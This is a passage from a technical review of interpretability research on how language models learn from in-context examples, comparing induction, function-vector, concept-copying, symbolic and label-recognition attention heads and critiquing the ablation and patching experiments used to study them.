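Excluding the right answer from the demonstrations in this way also changed the overall average to 22.1 percent for the altered model and 15.1 percent for the ordinary one. This comparison is biased toward the altered model, because a tendency to copy can only hurt performance when every demonstration of a two-label task has the wrong label.

A stricter version of the training also ignored tokens that only resembled something the model could copy, which amounted to 52.5 percent of the data. This model averaged 10.9 percent over the 34 tasks. Şahin and colleagues point out that such heavy filtering may remove useful material unrelated to copying, so the low score doesn't show that the tasks depend on copying. The ordinary model's accuracy was also low, at 0.7 percent on antonyms. Larger models might develop differently, although the researchers saw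 similar trends in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

### What the token-loss difference leaves out

The same experiment helps to explain why the two measures diverge. The altered model's token-loss difference got worse over training even as the model learned to do few-shot tasks. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the difference only from tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden early improvement disappeared, and the two models did about equally well. On ordinary text, the token-loss difference seems to measure mostly copying, because so much text repeats itself.

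Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) provide another part of the explanation in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They repeated the removal experiments on three models of about 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. Another began with four layers and grew to 36 during training, as the researchers repeatedly duplicated the middle four and let the copies train separately. The last was a looped model with 28 distinct layers, eight of which ran twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

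As in the earlier study, removing FV heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did in every model, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. But when the researchers removed larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads harmed the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. How much a model relies on each mechanism therefore depends partly on how it is built.

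The way the grown model was trained may explain this. Kapl and colleagues traced the model's 12 strongest induction heads back to only four heads in the original four layers. Ten of the 12 came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. Duplicating layers had spread these early copying heads through the network. FV heads again appeared later in training than induction heads. The comparison used only one training run per model, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

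The researchers also measured how much the loss rose at each position in a text after they removed 9 percent of the heads. When they removed FV heads, the increase soon levelled off. When they removed induction heads, it grew with position, as one would expect if there is more to copy later in the text.

Suppose, as an invented example, that removing FV heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token. The token-loss difference doesn't change, even though the model now predicts text much worse. Now suppose that removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.20 at the 500th. The token-loss difference falls by 0.15 nats, even though this removal damages the model less at both positions.

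Something like this happened in the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. Removing FV heads harmed its predictions more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text, but ranking them by token-loss difference gave the opposite order. So the apparent double dissociation depends partly on subtracting one loss from another. In the grown and looped models, however, induction heads eventually became more important than FV heads for predicting later tokens, so the reversal there does not come only from the subtraction.

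The two measures also moved in opposite directions when no heads were removed. Kapl and colleagues found that few-shot performance rose during training while the token-loss difference fell. The difference fell because predictions improved more for early tokens than for late ones, so a falling token-loss difference doesn't mean that a model is getting worse at learning from demonstrations.

### What removal can miss

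Copying is especially likely to have backup heads, which compensate when others are missing. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models with models that have a separate, built-in copying component. On sequences of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads, while the models with the component had four and copied better. This suggests that several of the heads in an ordinary model probably do similar work. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes disabling up to ten induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B and infers that the model can compensate for losing some of them on tasks that depend on meaning.

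Even without a backup, rescaling can hide a head's contribution. Models rescale the final vector before turning it into scores for words. Olsson and colleagues warn that if two heads add similar information, the rescaling partly makes up for the loss of one. Most of these studies remove heads in groups, which reduces this problem but creates another when heads in the group have opposing effects.

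Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Each prompt had four pairs of digits labelled A or B under a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is more than 7", followed by a new pair. Some heads increased the gap between the log-probability of the correct label and that of the wrong one, and others decreased it. Removing the heads that increased the gap lowered it by 0.25 nats, removing the heads that decreased it raised it by 0.29, and removing both groups barely changed it. Removing only the heads that decreased the gap raised accuracy from 54.6 to 61.4 percent.

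Wang selected these heads by their sensitivity to the demonstrations' labels, so they may not be the heads Yin and Steinhardt would have picked. Still, the result shows that a small average effect doesn't rule out a large role. The effect also depends on the task, since a group of heads that pushed the model away from the right answer under one rule pushed it toward the right answer for antonyms.

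The 2 percent cut-off also affects the comparison. In a model with 1,024 heads, sparing the top 2 percent by FV score protects about 20. A head ranked 25th is unprotected and will be removed with the induction heads if its induction score is high enough. Every model has a top 2 percent, even if none of its heads fits the description of an FV head well. Yin and Steinhardt found very low FV scores in both Pythia 70M and Llama 2. But their findings do not depend much on how they disable heads, because replacing outputs with zeros or with the output of another head gave similar results.

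A more basic asymmetry is that researchers choose the two kinds of heads by different criteria. A head gets a high FV score for helping the model produce correct answers in few-shot prompts, and the experiment then tests whether removing it lowers few-shot accuracy. A head gets a high induction score for where it attends in random text, whether or not this affects any answer. The test therefore favors FV heads. Using different tasks for selection and testing shows that their importance carries over to new tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage. A fairer test might compare FV heads with the heads that contribute most to correct copying, measured by their effect on the output.

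Comparing damage across two measures is also difficult. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to test whether language models have separate abilities for comprehension and production, but abandoned the attempt. Scores for relative damage depended too much on the choice of scaling. Both abilities were also measured from the same next-token probabilities, which alone made them appear linked. Yin and Steinhardt avoid the scaling problem by comparing two kinds of head on one measure at a time, but few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference still come from the same output probabilities.

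Finally, it matters where in the prompt a researcher disables a head. In their few-shot tests, Kapl and colleagues replaced outputs only at the last token of the prompt and at the tokens the model then generated. Induction heads could still work normally throughout the demonstrations, and might pass on information that FV heads use at the end. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* makes this plausible, since in its experiments FV heads attended to more useful demonstrations when the demonstrations could exchange information. In their token-loss tests, Kapl and colleagues disabled the heads at every position. The token-loss tests therefore removed all of the induction heads' influence and the few-shot tests only part of it, which could exaggerate the contrast between the two measures. Crosbie and Shutova replaced outputs throughout the prompt, which may be another reason induction heads mattered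 more in their results.

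## Heads that copy meanings and abstract patterns

Comparing copying heads with FV heads makes sense only if copying text and representing a task are different functions. An ordinary induction head repeats a token exactly, but Olsson and colleagues had earlier found a few induction heads that match words across languages. Two studies from 2025 make this distinction even less clear. One found heads that copy a word's meaning, which the model can then express in another language. The other found heads that pick up an abstract pattern, such as "the third item repeats the first", and whose output works like a function vector.

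### Two routes for copying a word

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) propose that language models copy text by two routes, either token by token or as whole words. They borrow the idea from research on reading. People can sound out a word letter by letter or recognise it whole, and brain damage can spare one route and not the other. One patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he could still understand the words but not sound them out.

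Models often split a word into tokens that mean little by themselves. "Waxwing", the name of a bird, becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". An ordinary induction head would copy these one at a time. A head that copies the whole word should carry information about "ax" even before the model has written "w". The researchers used this difference to find such heads:

1. Make a prompt from some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w". The model should continue with "ax".
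2. Replace the whole first half with other random tokens, so that the model has no "waxwing" to copy.
3. Run this altered prompt again, but at the token just before the final "w", replace one head's output with its output from the original prompt.
4. Record how much the probability of "ax" rises one token later.

The average rise over 1,024 names and terms is the head's concept-copying score. For the token-copying score, the researchers used random tokens in place of the word and looked at the very next token. In symbols:

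concept-copying score = P(second token of the word | head's output patched in) − P(second token of the word)

token-copying score = P(next random token | head's output patched in) − P(next random token)

When Feucht and colleagues measured the second token of a random sequence, the largest effects were at least three times smaller than for real names. This suggests that heads with high concept-copying scores don't simply carry several tokens at once regardless of meaning.

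They scored every head in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B for token copying and concept copying. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama 3 and negatively correlated in the others, and few heads ranked near the top on both. When Llama 2 is about to copy "windowpane" (the tokens "window", "p" and "ane"), its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane", where the model has read the whole word. Some heads attend to both. The individual effects are tiny. The top concept head in Llama 2 raised the probability by only 0.11 percentage points on average, about ten times as much as the next head. Tests that remove or move many heads at once are therefore more convincing than the scores.

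(Opiełka and colleagues use "concept" for something else. Their concept heads track a relation such as "opposite", while these carry the meaning of a particular word.)

### Removing one route at a time

For the removal tests, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts with two parallel lists of ten words. A shortened version looks like this:

```
French vocab:
1. neige
2. pomme
3. mort
English translation:
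1. snow
2. apple
3.
```

In other versions the second list gave synonyms, antonyms or capitalised words, or repeated the first list exactly. The words to repeat were either English or nonsense made from random tokens. The researchers disabled the top heads by each score throughout the prompt. In Llama 2 the results were:

| Task | Token-copying heads removed | Concept-copying heads removed |
|---|---|---|
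| Repeat nonsense | Fails | Little change |
| Translate, give a synonym or give an antonym | Little change | Accuracy drops sharply |
| Repeat English words | Little change | Little change |

This is a double dissociation, and in one way a better one than the contrast between induction heads and FV heads, because it uses accuracy as the measure throughout. The researchers also chose the concept heads using prompts that involved no translation, synonyms or antonyms, so the selection did not favor those heads on these tasks. It did favor the token heads on their task, because the researchers both chose and tested them on copying random tokens.

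In the last row, removing either kind of head does little because both routes can copy an English word.

With 32 token heads disabled, out of 1,024 heads in total, Llama 2 could no longer repeat a sentence exactly but could still paraphrase it. For example, it changed "in many cases" to "many times" and reordered the clauses. When Llama 3 had to copy a short Python loop, it wrote an equivalent one-line version. It was the only one of the four models whose rewritten code was correct, so paraphrasing doesn't always preserve the meaning.

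The other models fit this pattern less well. In OLMo 2, removing concept heads also harmed the copying of nonsense. In Pythia, removing token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms, and the paraphrases were poor. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two routes may still be partly fused in Pythia, which trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others trained on at least 2 trillion. This is only a guess, because there are just four models and they differ in many other ways.

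Removing concept heads did less damage to translation when the researchers used only single-token words, although the pattern was still visible. For such words, copying the token is nearly the same as copying the word, so token heads may be able to help with both.

### Swapping the word or the language

If concept heads carry a meaning that belongs to no particular language, moving their outputs from one translation prompt to another should change the word and leave the language alone. Suppose one prompt gives five French words with their English translations and ends in "chien" (dog). A second prompt does the same from German to Russian and ends in "Buch" (book). The researchers patch outputs from the first prompt into the last token of the second, and again at each token the model then writes. With these invented words, the expected results are:

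| Patched into the German-to-Russian prompt | Meaning expressed | Language | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | book | Russian | книга |
| Outputs of the concept heads | dog | Russian | собака |
| Outputs of the FV heads | book | English | book |

The actual results mostly followed this pattern. In one example on Feucht and colleagues' project page, the first prompt translates "niño" (child) from Spanish to Italian, and the second translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Patching the concept heads from the first prompt into the second made the model write "孩子", the Chinese for "child". In Llama 2, the effect was strongest with about 80 heads patched. Patching the FV heads from French-to-English prompts into German-to-Russian ones made the model answer in English with the meaning unchanged.

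The evidence for the FV heads is weaker. Patching them from Spanish-to-Italian prompts into Japanese-to-Chinese ones did not make the model answer in Italian. English may also be a special case, because models see so much of it in training that they could default to it when a patch disrupts their processing. The concept swap worked least well for the languages where the FV swap worked best, so no pair of prompts shows both swaps working at full strength.

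Still, the swaps suggest that the two kinds of head supply different parts of one answer:

answer = the word for (meaning from the concept heads) in (language from the FV heads)

Translation needs both the heads that copy meanings and the FV heads, so it makes little sense to ask which kind contributes more. When Feucht and colleagues removed FV heads instead, accuracy also fell sharply on the tasks that exact copying can't solve. Yin and Steinhardt ranked FV heads above induction heads, but the induction heads they studied copy tokens, so their ranking doesn't show how much few-shot accuracy depends on copied meanings.

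This division also fits the "salty" experiment, in which a function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French words. But the same head sometimes does both jobs. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had by far the highest FV score.

A follow-up study gives a closer look at what the two kinds of head carry. Each head has a matrix that determines which information it extracts from a vector and adds to the residual stream. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up these matrices for the top 80 concept heads in Llama 2 and used the sum as a filter on the vectors for single words. They then tried sums such as

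Athens − Greece + China = Beijing

and checked whether the nearest word in the task's list was the right one. It was 80 percent of the time with the filter and 47 percent without it. A filter made from token heads worked better for spelling, as in "coding − code + dance = dancing". The concept heads therefore seem to pick out the part of a word's vector that concerns its meaning, even outside any copying task. That part is smaller than the whole vector, since the sums worked as well when the researchers kept only 256 of its 4,096 dimensions.

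### Finding a pattern in random tokens

A translation prompt still contains words that the model knows. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used random tokens instead, so that the model can rely only on the pattern:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The third item repeats the first, a pattern they call ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under an ABB pattern, in which the third item repeats the second, it would be "ixe". An ordinary induction head is no help here, because neither "ks" nor "ixe" occurs in an earlier line. Llama 3.1 70B nevertheless got 95 percent of such prompts right with two complete lines to learn from. Yang, Campbell and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

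1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* work at the third item of each complete line. They attend to the earlier item that matches it and pick up that item's place in the line, but not its identity. This in effect labels the third item as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third items of the complete lines, find the label A there, and predict that an A comes next.
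3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* attend to the item in the last line that has the label A and copy it, which gives "ks".

On this account, representing the task and copying are successive steps of one computation. The first two stages work out what to copy, and the third copies it.

To test for the labels, the researchers needed a second prompt with the same tokens and the same answer but the other pattern:

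```
ilege ^ iac ^ iac
yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ixe ^ ks ^
```

The answer is "ks" again, but this time because it is the B. Suppose a head's output in this prompt carries the token itself. Patching that output into the first prompt should then change nothing, because the third items and the answer are the same in both. If the output carries the label B, the patch should make the model look for the B in the first prompt, which is "ixe". The measure of success is

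effect = [s(ixe) − s(ks)] with the patch − [s(ixe) − s(ks)] without it

where s is the score that the model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities.

The patches that worked were in early layers at the third items and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the first two stages predict. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern and swapped the two tokens in the last line, which changes the answer but not its label. This time the effect came from later layers at the end of the prompt. They then disabled each kind of head, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled heads at random instead, they had to disable almost every head in the model to get the same result.

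The labels aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head also carried some information about the particular tokens. But a simple classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98 percent accurate on a completely different set, so part of the output represents the pattern alone.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues found all three kinds of head in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The older GPT-2 models did badly on the task and showed no robust sign of the first kind. The same three stages appeared in puzzles about letter sequences and in word analogies based on antonyms or synonyms. The heads for the analogies were largely different, though, so the model seems to use different sets of heads to carry out the same stages for different kinds of pattern.

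### Symbolic induction and function vectors

The researchers also compared symbolic induction heads with ordinary induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads, the two kinds in the debate over few-shot accuracy. Across the heads of Llama 3.1 70B, the effect that identifies symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.11 with the ordinary induction score and 0.86 with the FV score. They concluded that symbolic and ordinary induction heads are disjoint sets, and that symbolic induction heads are essentially the heads that produce function vectors.

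Both conclusions are a little too strong. A weak correlation across 5,120 heads, most of which do neither job, doesn't rule out some overlap, and Yin and Steinhardt had found that FV heads tend to have high ordinary induction scores. The high correlation is partly a result of how the scores were measured. According to the first version of the study, the FV scores came from ABA and ABB prompts, not the wide range of tasks Todd and colleagues used, so both scores measure how much a patch at the end of the prompt changes the answer to the same kind of puzzle.

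Adding function vectors to prompts directly would give better evidence, and Wessel reports such a test in three model families in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. A prompt with no complete lines doesn't reveal the pattern, but adding a function vector raised accuracy to as much as 86 percent, so the vector could largely replace the induction stage. Wessel also found that patches from this stage still work between prompts with no tokens in common, as they should if they carry a label rather than a token.

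But function vectors may form earlier in the prompt than the last token. When Yang, Campbell and colleagues calculated FV scores at the third items instead, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with symbol abstraction heads and only 0.06 with symbolic induction heads. They suggest that the model first works out the pattern within each line and then combines the results at the end. This fits well with what Wang, Wang and colleagues found, that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of contributions from individual demonstrations.

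### One operation or a shared name?

Researchers now apply the word "induction" to heads that copy tokens, meanings and labels, perhaps because all of these heads perform the same general operation of finding a matching place earlier in the text and bringing forward what is there. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022. If a head matches things that are similar in some abstract way, exact copying is the special case in which those things are identical. Olsson and colleagues also suggested that a head might always do the same thing but receive different inputs. It would copy tokens when it receives them directly, and meanings when earlier layers have turned, say, an English word and its French translation into similar vectors.

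Some results support a common origin for token heads and concept heads. A few heads in Llama 2 attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word, and some of OLMo 2's strongest concept heads began training as token heads. But Pythia showed no such clear pattern, and Şahin and colleagues found that concept heads, like FV heads, still develop when training discourages copying.

That different heads do the copying, and that a model can lose one kind and keep the other, doesn't settle the matter. A program can use the same procedure in two places, and deleting one copy leaves the other working. It is more useful to compare what each kind of head matches and what it brings forward:

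| Kind of head | What it seems to match | What it brings forward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary induction head | The token just before | The next token |
| Concept-copying head | Possibly also the text just before | The meaning of a whole word |
| Symbolic induction head | The place within a demonstration | A label such as A |

Concept heads seem closely related to ordinary induction heads and may differ only in what they copy. Like an ordinary induction head, a concept head could find "waxwing" in the scoring prompts by matching the random tokens before it, and the French word in the vocabulary lists by matching its number. Feucht and colleagues did not establish how the heads find the word, so this is a conjecture.

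Symbolic induction heads resemble ordinary induction heads less closely. Both look back for a precedent, but they use different rules to find it. An exact counterpart of ordinary induction would look for earlier places where the same label came just before. With ABA and ABB, this predicts the same behaviour as looking for the same position in each line, so Yang, Campbell and colleagues also tested four-item patterns such as AABA and ABCB, for which the predictions differ. In these tests, the heads mainly matched by position.

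The original term, "induction head", already had two definitions. An interpretability researcher explains in the forum post *some common confusion about induction heads* that one describes a two-head circuit in a small model, while the other describes how a head behaves on repeated random tokens. A head in a large model can fit the second definition without using the circuit. It may do something more complicated in ordinary text and copy only when the text is meaningless. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) found that even the ordinary induction heads of a single model follow different strategies when a token has previously been followed by several different tokens.

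A network can also apply an abstract pattern without an induction step. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB with one complete line per prompt. The models developed symbol abstraction heads, but neither of the other two kinds. They stored the two items of the last line in separate parts of the residual stream and, depending on the pattern, rotated the correct one into the part that determines the output. The induction step may have been missing because a prompt with only one complete line has nothing to combine across lines.

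"Induction" is therefore best understood as a name for a family of related operations. Provisionally, the operation seems to be the same for tokens and word meanings. The resemblance is looser for labels, and a description general enough to include them ("attend to a relevant earlier place and bring something forward") fits almost any attention head.

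## Heads that find the possible labels and heads that choose among them

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied how a head's output affects the possible answers, rather than what the head copies. To locate Pan and colleagues' two abilities inside the model, they scored every attention head separately for task recognition and task learning, then removed the heads that scored highest.

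### Two scores for one output

A model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary. It scores a token by taking the dot product of that token's vector and the final vector in the residual stream. Since the final vector is a sum that includes each head's output, each head adds its own amount to each token's score.

Suppose these vectors had only three coordinates, and the task was to label reviews "positive" or "negative":

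positive = (0.5, 1, 0)

negative = (−0.5, 1, 0)

banana = (0, 0, 1)

The first coordinate separates the two labels, the second is common to both, and the third is unrelated to either. All combinations of the two label vectors lie in the plane where the third coordinate is zero. A head that outputs (0, 3, 1) adds 3 to the score of each label and 1 to the score of "banana", so it makes the labels more likely without favouring either one.

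The recognition score is the length of the part of the output that lies in the label plane. Here that part is (0, 3, 0), so the score is 3. The learning score measures how far that part favours the right label. If the review is full of praise, the right label minus the wrong one is (1, 0, 0). The dot product of this difference with the output is 0, so the learning score is 0 as well. In symbols, with a for the head's output, P for the projection onto the space that the label vectors span, and w for a label's vector:

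recognition score = ‖P a‖

learning score = average over the wrong labels of a · (w_right − w_wrong) / ‖P a‖

Here are the scores for four invented heads:

| Head | Output | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 3, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| B | (0.4, 0.3, 2) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | (0, −3, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| D | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |

Head A is a typical recognition head and head B a typical learning head. Heads C and D show oddities in the scores. Head C makes both labels less likely, but its recognition score equals head A's because the score is a length, which can't be negative. Head D strongly favours the right label and scores high on both measures. The learning score doesn't depend on the size of a head's output, so head B would still score 0.8 if its output were a hundred times weaker.

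Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found about two dozen heads in Qwen3 4B that suppress whichever label the model has read most recently. Removing these heads nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label.

A simpler method adds up how much each head raises the labels' scores. Yang, Cho and Inoue tried this and found that the heads that raised the right label's score most usually raised the wrong labels' scores too. Removing true learning heads should leave the model guessing among the labels, but removing these heads did not. Their own recognition score also works better when the labels are replaced with near-synonyms. They used it to identify heads with the labels "positive" and "negative", then tested those heads with "favourable" and "unfavourable". In every model except Qwen2.5 32B, removing the heads found by their score hurt performance more than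 removing those found by the simpler method.

### Removing each kind of head

Yang, Cho and Inoue tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen and Yi families, on seven classification datasets. Two datasets contain film reviews, one contains subjective and objective sentences, one contains questions labelled by type, and three test whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset has two to six labels, and each prompt had eight demonstrations. For each dataset, they summed each head's scores over 50 prompts and selected the top 3 percent of heads by each score, which is about 30 heads in Llama 3 8B.

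They measured accuracy and also the share of answers that were any of the task's labels, right or wrong. The two are connected:

accuracy = share of answers from the label set × share of those that are right

In Llama 3 8B, removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers from the label set from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 percent but the share of label-set answers by only about 10 percent. The model still answered "positive" or "negative" but was worse at choosing between them. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 40.5 percent on these datasets. The other models showed a similar pattern.

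This falls short of a double dissociation, because removing the recognition heads harms both measures. A model that answers with a word that isn't one of the labels is also wrong. A double dissociation would also require evidence that a model without recognition heads still rates the right label above the wrong one, even when it rates some other word highest.

The selection also guarantees part of the result, because recognition heads are the ones whose outputs contain most of the label directions, so removing them should make labels less likely. It doesn't guarantee that 3 percent of the heads would matter so much, or that they would matter on other tasks. When the researchers found recognition heads on one film-review dataset and removed them on the other six datasets, accuracy in the Llama models fell to nearly zero on three of them and by less on the rest. The effect was weaker in the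 Qwen models.

Similar evidence came from a task in which the model must name a capital and then an antonym, as in "France, big -> Paris, small". Removing the recognition heads for one part harmed performance on the other, even though the two parts had completely different possible answers, but removing the learning heads for one part had little effect on the other.

The relative importance of the two kinds of head depends on the number of labels. A model that only finds the label set and then guesses gets 50 percent right with two labels, 17 percent with six, and 0.5 percent with 200 capital cities. Şahin and colleagues point out that when there are few labels, a model can get answers right by sampling from those in the prompt. Classification therefore makes finding the labels look more important than it would be in tasks such as translation.

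### Scrambled texts and new labels

If the two kinds of head work independently, damaging one part of the prompt should make one kind irrelevant and leave the other as important as before. Yang, Cho and Inoue first scrambled the letters of the demonstrations' texts, so that "I like it" became something like "tkl iieI", but kept the labels. Removing learning heads now made little difference to performance, while removing recognition heads still severely reduced it.

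They then kept the texts but replaced the labels with digits, "negative" with "0" and "positive" with "1". Removing the learning heads did about as much damage as with ordinary labels, but removing the recognition heads had little effect. This is the reverse case that was missing with ordinary prompts, although it comes from a different kind of prompt.

The result with digits is also a puzzle. A model that answers "0" or "1" still has to find the label set, so if recognition heads found whatever labels a prompt used, they should have mattered here too. The researchers explain that the label set had changed, whereas the heads were identified on prompts with the original words. But heads identified on film reviews did matter for datasets with the labels "true" and "false", so they aren't tied to "positive" and "negative" either.

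Gao and Gao offer a possible explanation. They compared invented labels with meaningful words such as "animal" and "food" in Qwen3 4B, and found 110 additional heads that mattered when the labels were words. With invented labels, these heads attended to much the same places but hardly affected the answer. Many more heads seem able to promote a familiar word than an invented label. Yang, Cho and Inoue's recognition heads may also specialise in meaningful words, and other heads may handle digits.

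### Adding the heads' outputs to a bare query

Yang, Cho and Inoue also used Todd and colleagues' method to build a vector from the average outputs of each kind of head, and added it to queries without demonstrations. Vectors from recognition heads brought accuracy close to its level with demonstrations, while vectors from learning heads helped less. In the two Qwen models, however, both kinds worked equally well. The researchers suggest that these models already recognised the labels fairly often, since their accuracy without demonstrations or an added vector was above 20 percent.

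The weak effect of the learning vectors is little evidence about the learning heads, however, because averaging removes the information these heads are supposed to supply. Suppose head B's output is (0.4, 0.3, 2) for a favourable review and (−0.4, 0.3, 2) for an unfavourable one. The average is (0, 0.3, 2), which no longer favours either label. A single fixed vector can make a model answer with a sentiment label, but it can't determine which label suits a new review.

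The order reversed when the model had to write freely. It was asked for a positive or negative film review of up to 30 words, and another language model rated the results from 0 to 10. Reviews written with vectors from learning heads were rated higher than those written with vectors from recognition heads. The same happened with book reviews, where the requested sentiments included "captivating" and "anticlimactic". Yi 34B was an exception on the film reviews, because adding the vectors made its reviews worse than using no vector.

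Yang, Cho and Inoue conclude that learning heads capture the mapping from a request to a suitable text, which matters more when there is no fixed list of answers. But the same averaging problem applies, because one vector served for both positive and negative requests. It could hardly contain the requested sentiment, which the model could read in the query anyway. The rating also combined whether the text was a film review with whether it had the right sentiment. With no vector, or with vectors from recognition heads, models often produced generic sentences only loosely about reviews. The learning vectors may have helped mainly by getting the model to write a real review, which seems closer to recognising a task than learning one.

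### A narrower meaning of "recognition"

Yang, Cho and Inoue use "recognition" only for finding the set of possible labels, while Pan and colleagues also use it for answering from knowledge gained in training. For example, the query in the prompt with random sentiment labels is "A quiet triumph." If the model answers "positive", Pan and colleagues attribute the whole answer to recognition. Under Yang, Cho and Inoue's definition, recognition only narrows the answer to "positive" or "negative", and choosing "positive" counts as learning, even though the model makes that choice using knowledge from training.

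The order of the layers also shows how narrow the new meaning is. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the top learning heads are at layer 17 on average and the top recognition heads at layer 26. So the model seems to choose a label before it has found the possible labels. To check this, Yang, Cho and Inoue converted the vectors between layers into scores for words. The right label began to outscore the wrong ones after only a few layers, but the labels as a group began to outscore unrelated words much later.

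They see no contradiction, because they define both abilities by their effect on the scores. Choosing widens the gap between the right label and the wrong ones, and recognition widens the gap between the labels and everything else. The definitions are consistent, but the late stage they identify is closer to preparing the answer than to working out what the task is. The right label's early lead might not depend on the task at all. A review that contains the word "wonderful" could push the model towards "positive" because the two words are related in meaning.

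Other researchers divide the process differently. Yang, Li and colleagues, who identified heads that name the task ("capital city"), also found "retrieval heads" that name the answer ("Tokyo"), and suspect that the first kind guides the second. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) separates the type of answer, such as a food or a sport, from the particular pairing, such as Tim with tennis. This is fairly close to finding labels and choosing among them, but the study looks for the type of answer in late feed-forward layers rather than in attention heads. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a "task recognition head" averages information over a whole sequence to identify which random process produced it. The shared term "recognition head" is therefore weak evidence that two of these studies found the same thing.

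### Do the learning heads learn?

The top recognition heads attend mostly to the labels in the demonstrations, as expected. The top learning heads attend mainly to the query, which is odd because the input-label pairs they are supposed to learn from are in the demonstrations. A head that attends to "A quiet triumph" and makes "positive" more likely could be applying a mapping that the model learned during training.

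The attention pattern alone can't settle this, because the query comes after the demonstrations and earlier heads may already have added information from the demonstrations to the query's tokens. The scrambled prompts are better evidence that the learning heads depend on the demonstrations, because these heads no longer mattered even though the model could still read the query. But the model might use readable demonstrations only to identify which familiar task to apply.

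Reversing the labels should help show whether the learning heads apply a mapping known from training or a new one from the prompt, since the two then give opposite answers. When Yang, Cho and Inoue reversed the labels, removing these heads raised accuracy. This means the heads were applying the old mapping if accuracy was measured against the reversed labels, but the new one if it was measured against the true labels. The researchers explain that reversal invalidates the mapping these heads had captured, which fits the first interpretation and suggests that the heads apply knowledge from training.

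Gao and Gao measured the two influences separately in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their measure, the margin, is the log-probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. In Qwen3 4B, the margin was 5.40 nats with natural word labels and 0.35 nats when the two words were exchanged. With natural labels, the demonstrations and the words' meanings favour the same answer, while with exchanged labels they favour opposite answers. The two parts are therefore

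part from the demonstrations = (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.9 nats

part from the words' meanings = (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.5 nats

Nearly half of the preference came from knowledge of what the labels mean. Yang, Cho and Inoue calculated their learning score with meaningful labels, so it can't separate this knowledge from what a head learned from the prompt. Calculating the score again with the labels swapped would help, because only a head that learned from the prompt should switch its preference.

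With invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", Gao and Gao could trace how the model learns the pairs:

1. About 20 heads in the middle layers add to each label's position the class of the sentence before it, for example that this "foo" followed a compliment.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the query.
3. About 90 heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.

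To test the third step, they replaced the sentence in one demonstration with a sentence of the opposite class but kept the original label. This lowered the margin by 1.80 nats. Patching only the outputs of 20 of the upper heads from the changed prompt into the original prompt lowered it by 1.08 nats. Those heads therefore carry much of what the model learned from the pairs.

Like Yang, Cho and Inoue's recognition heads, these heads attend to labels, but they attend more to the matching ones. With two classes, the sharpest heads put 60 to 80 percent of their attention on the matching labels. They find a label and choose it in the same step, much as head D does. Yang, Cho and Inoue's learning heads are more like the heads in the second step, which read the query. This would also explain why the learning heads still mattered when the labels were digits. They could supply the information that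 the query is a compliment, and later heads could turn that into "positive" or "1" as the prompt requires.

Measuring a head's output directly against the labels' vectors may hide such a sequence, because the measure favours heads that act last. In Qwen3 4B, attention heads in the last six layers directly contributed 0.66 nats of a 0.68-nat margin. The layers with most of the label-matching heads directly contributed only 0.14 nats, and other components slightly reduced the total. Much of the matching heads' influence reached the answer through later layers. The recognition score is also biased towards late heads, which is probably one reason recognition heads are found so deep in the network.

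### The disagreement over induction heads

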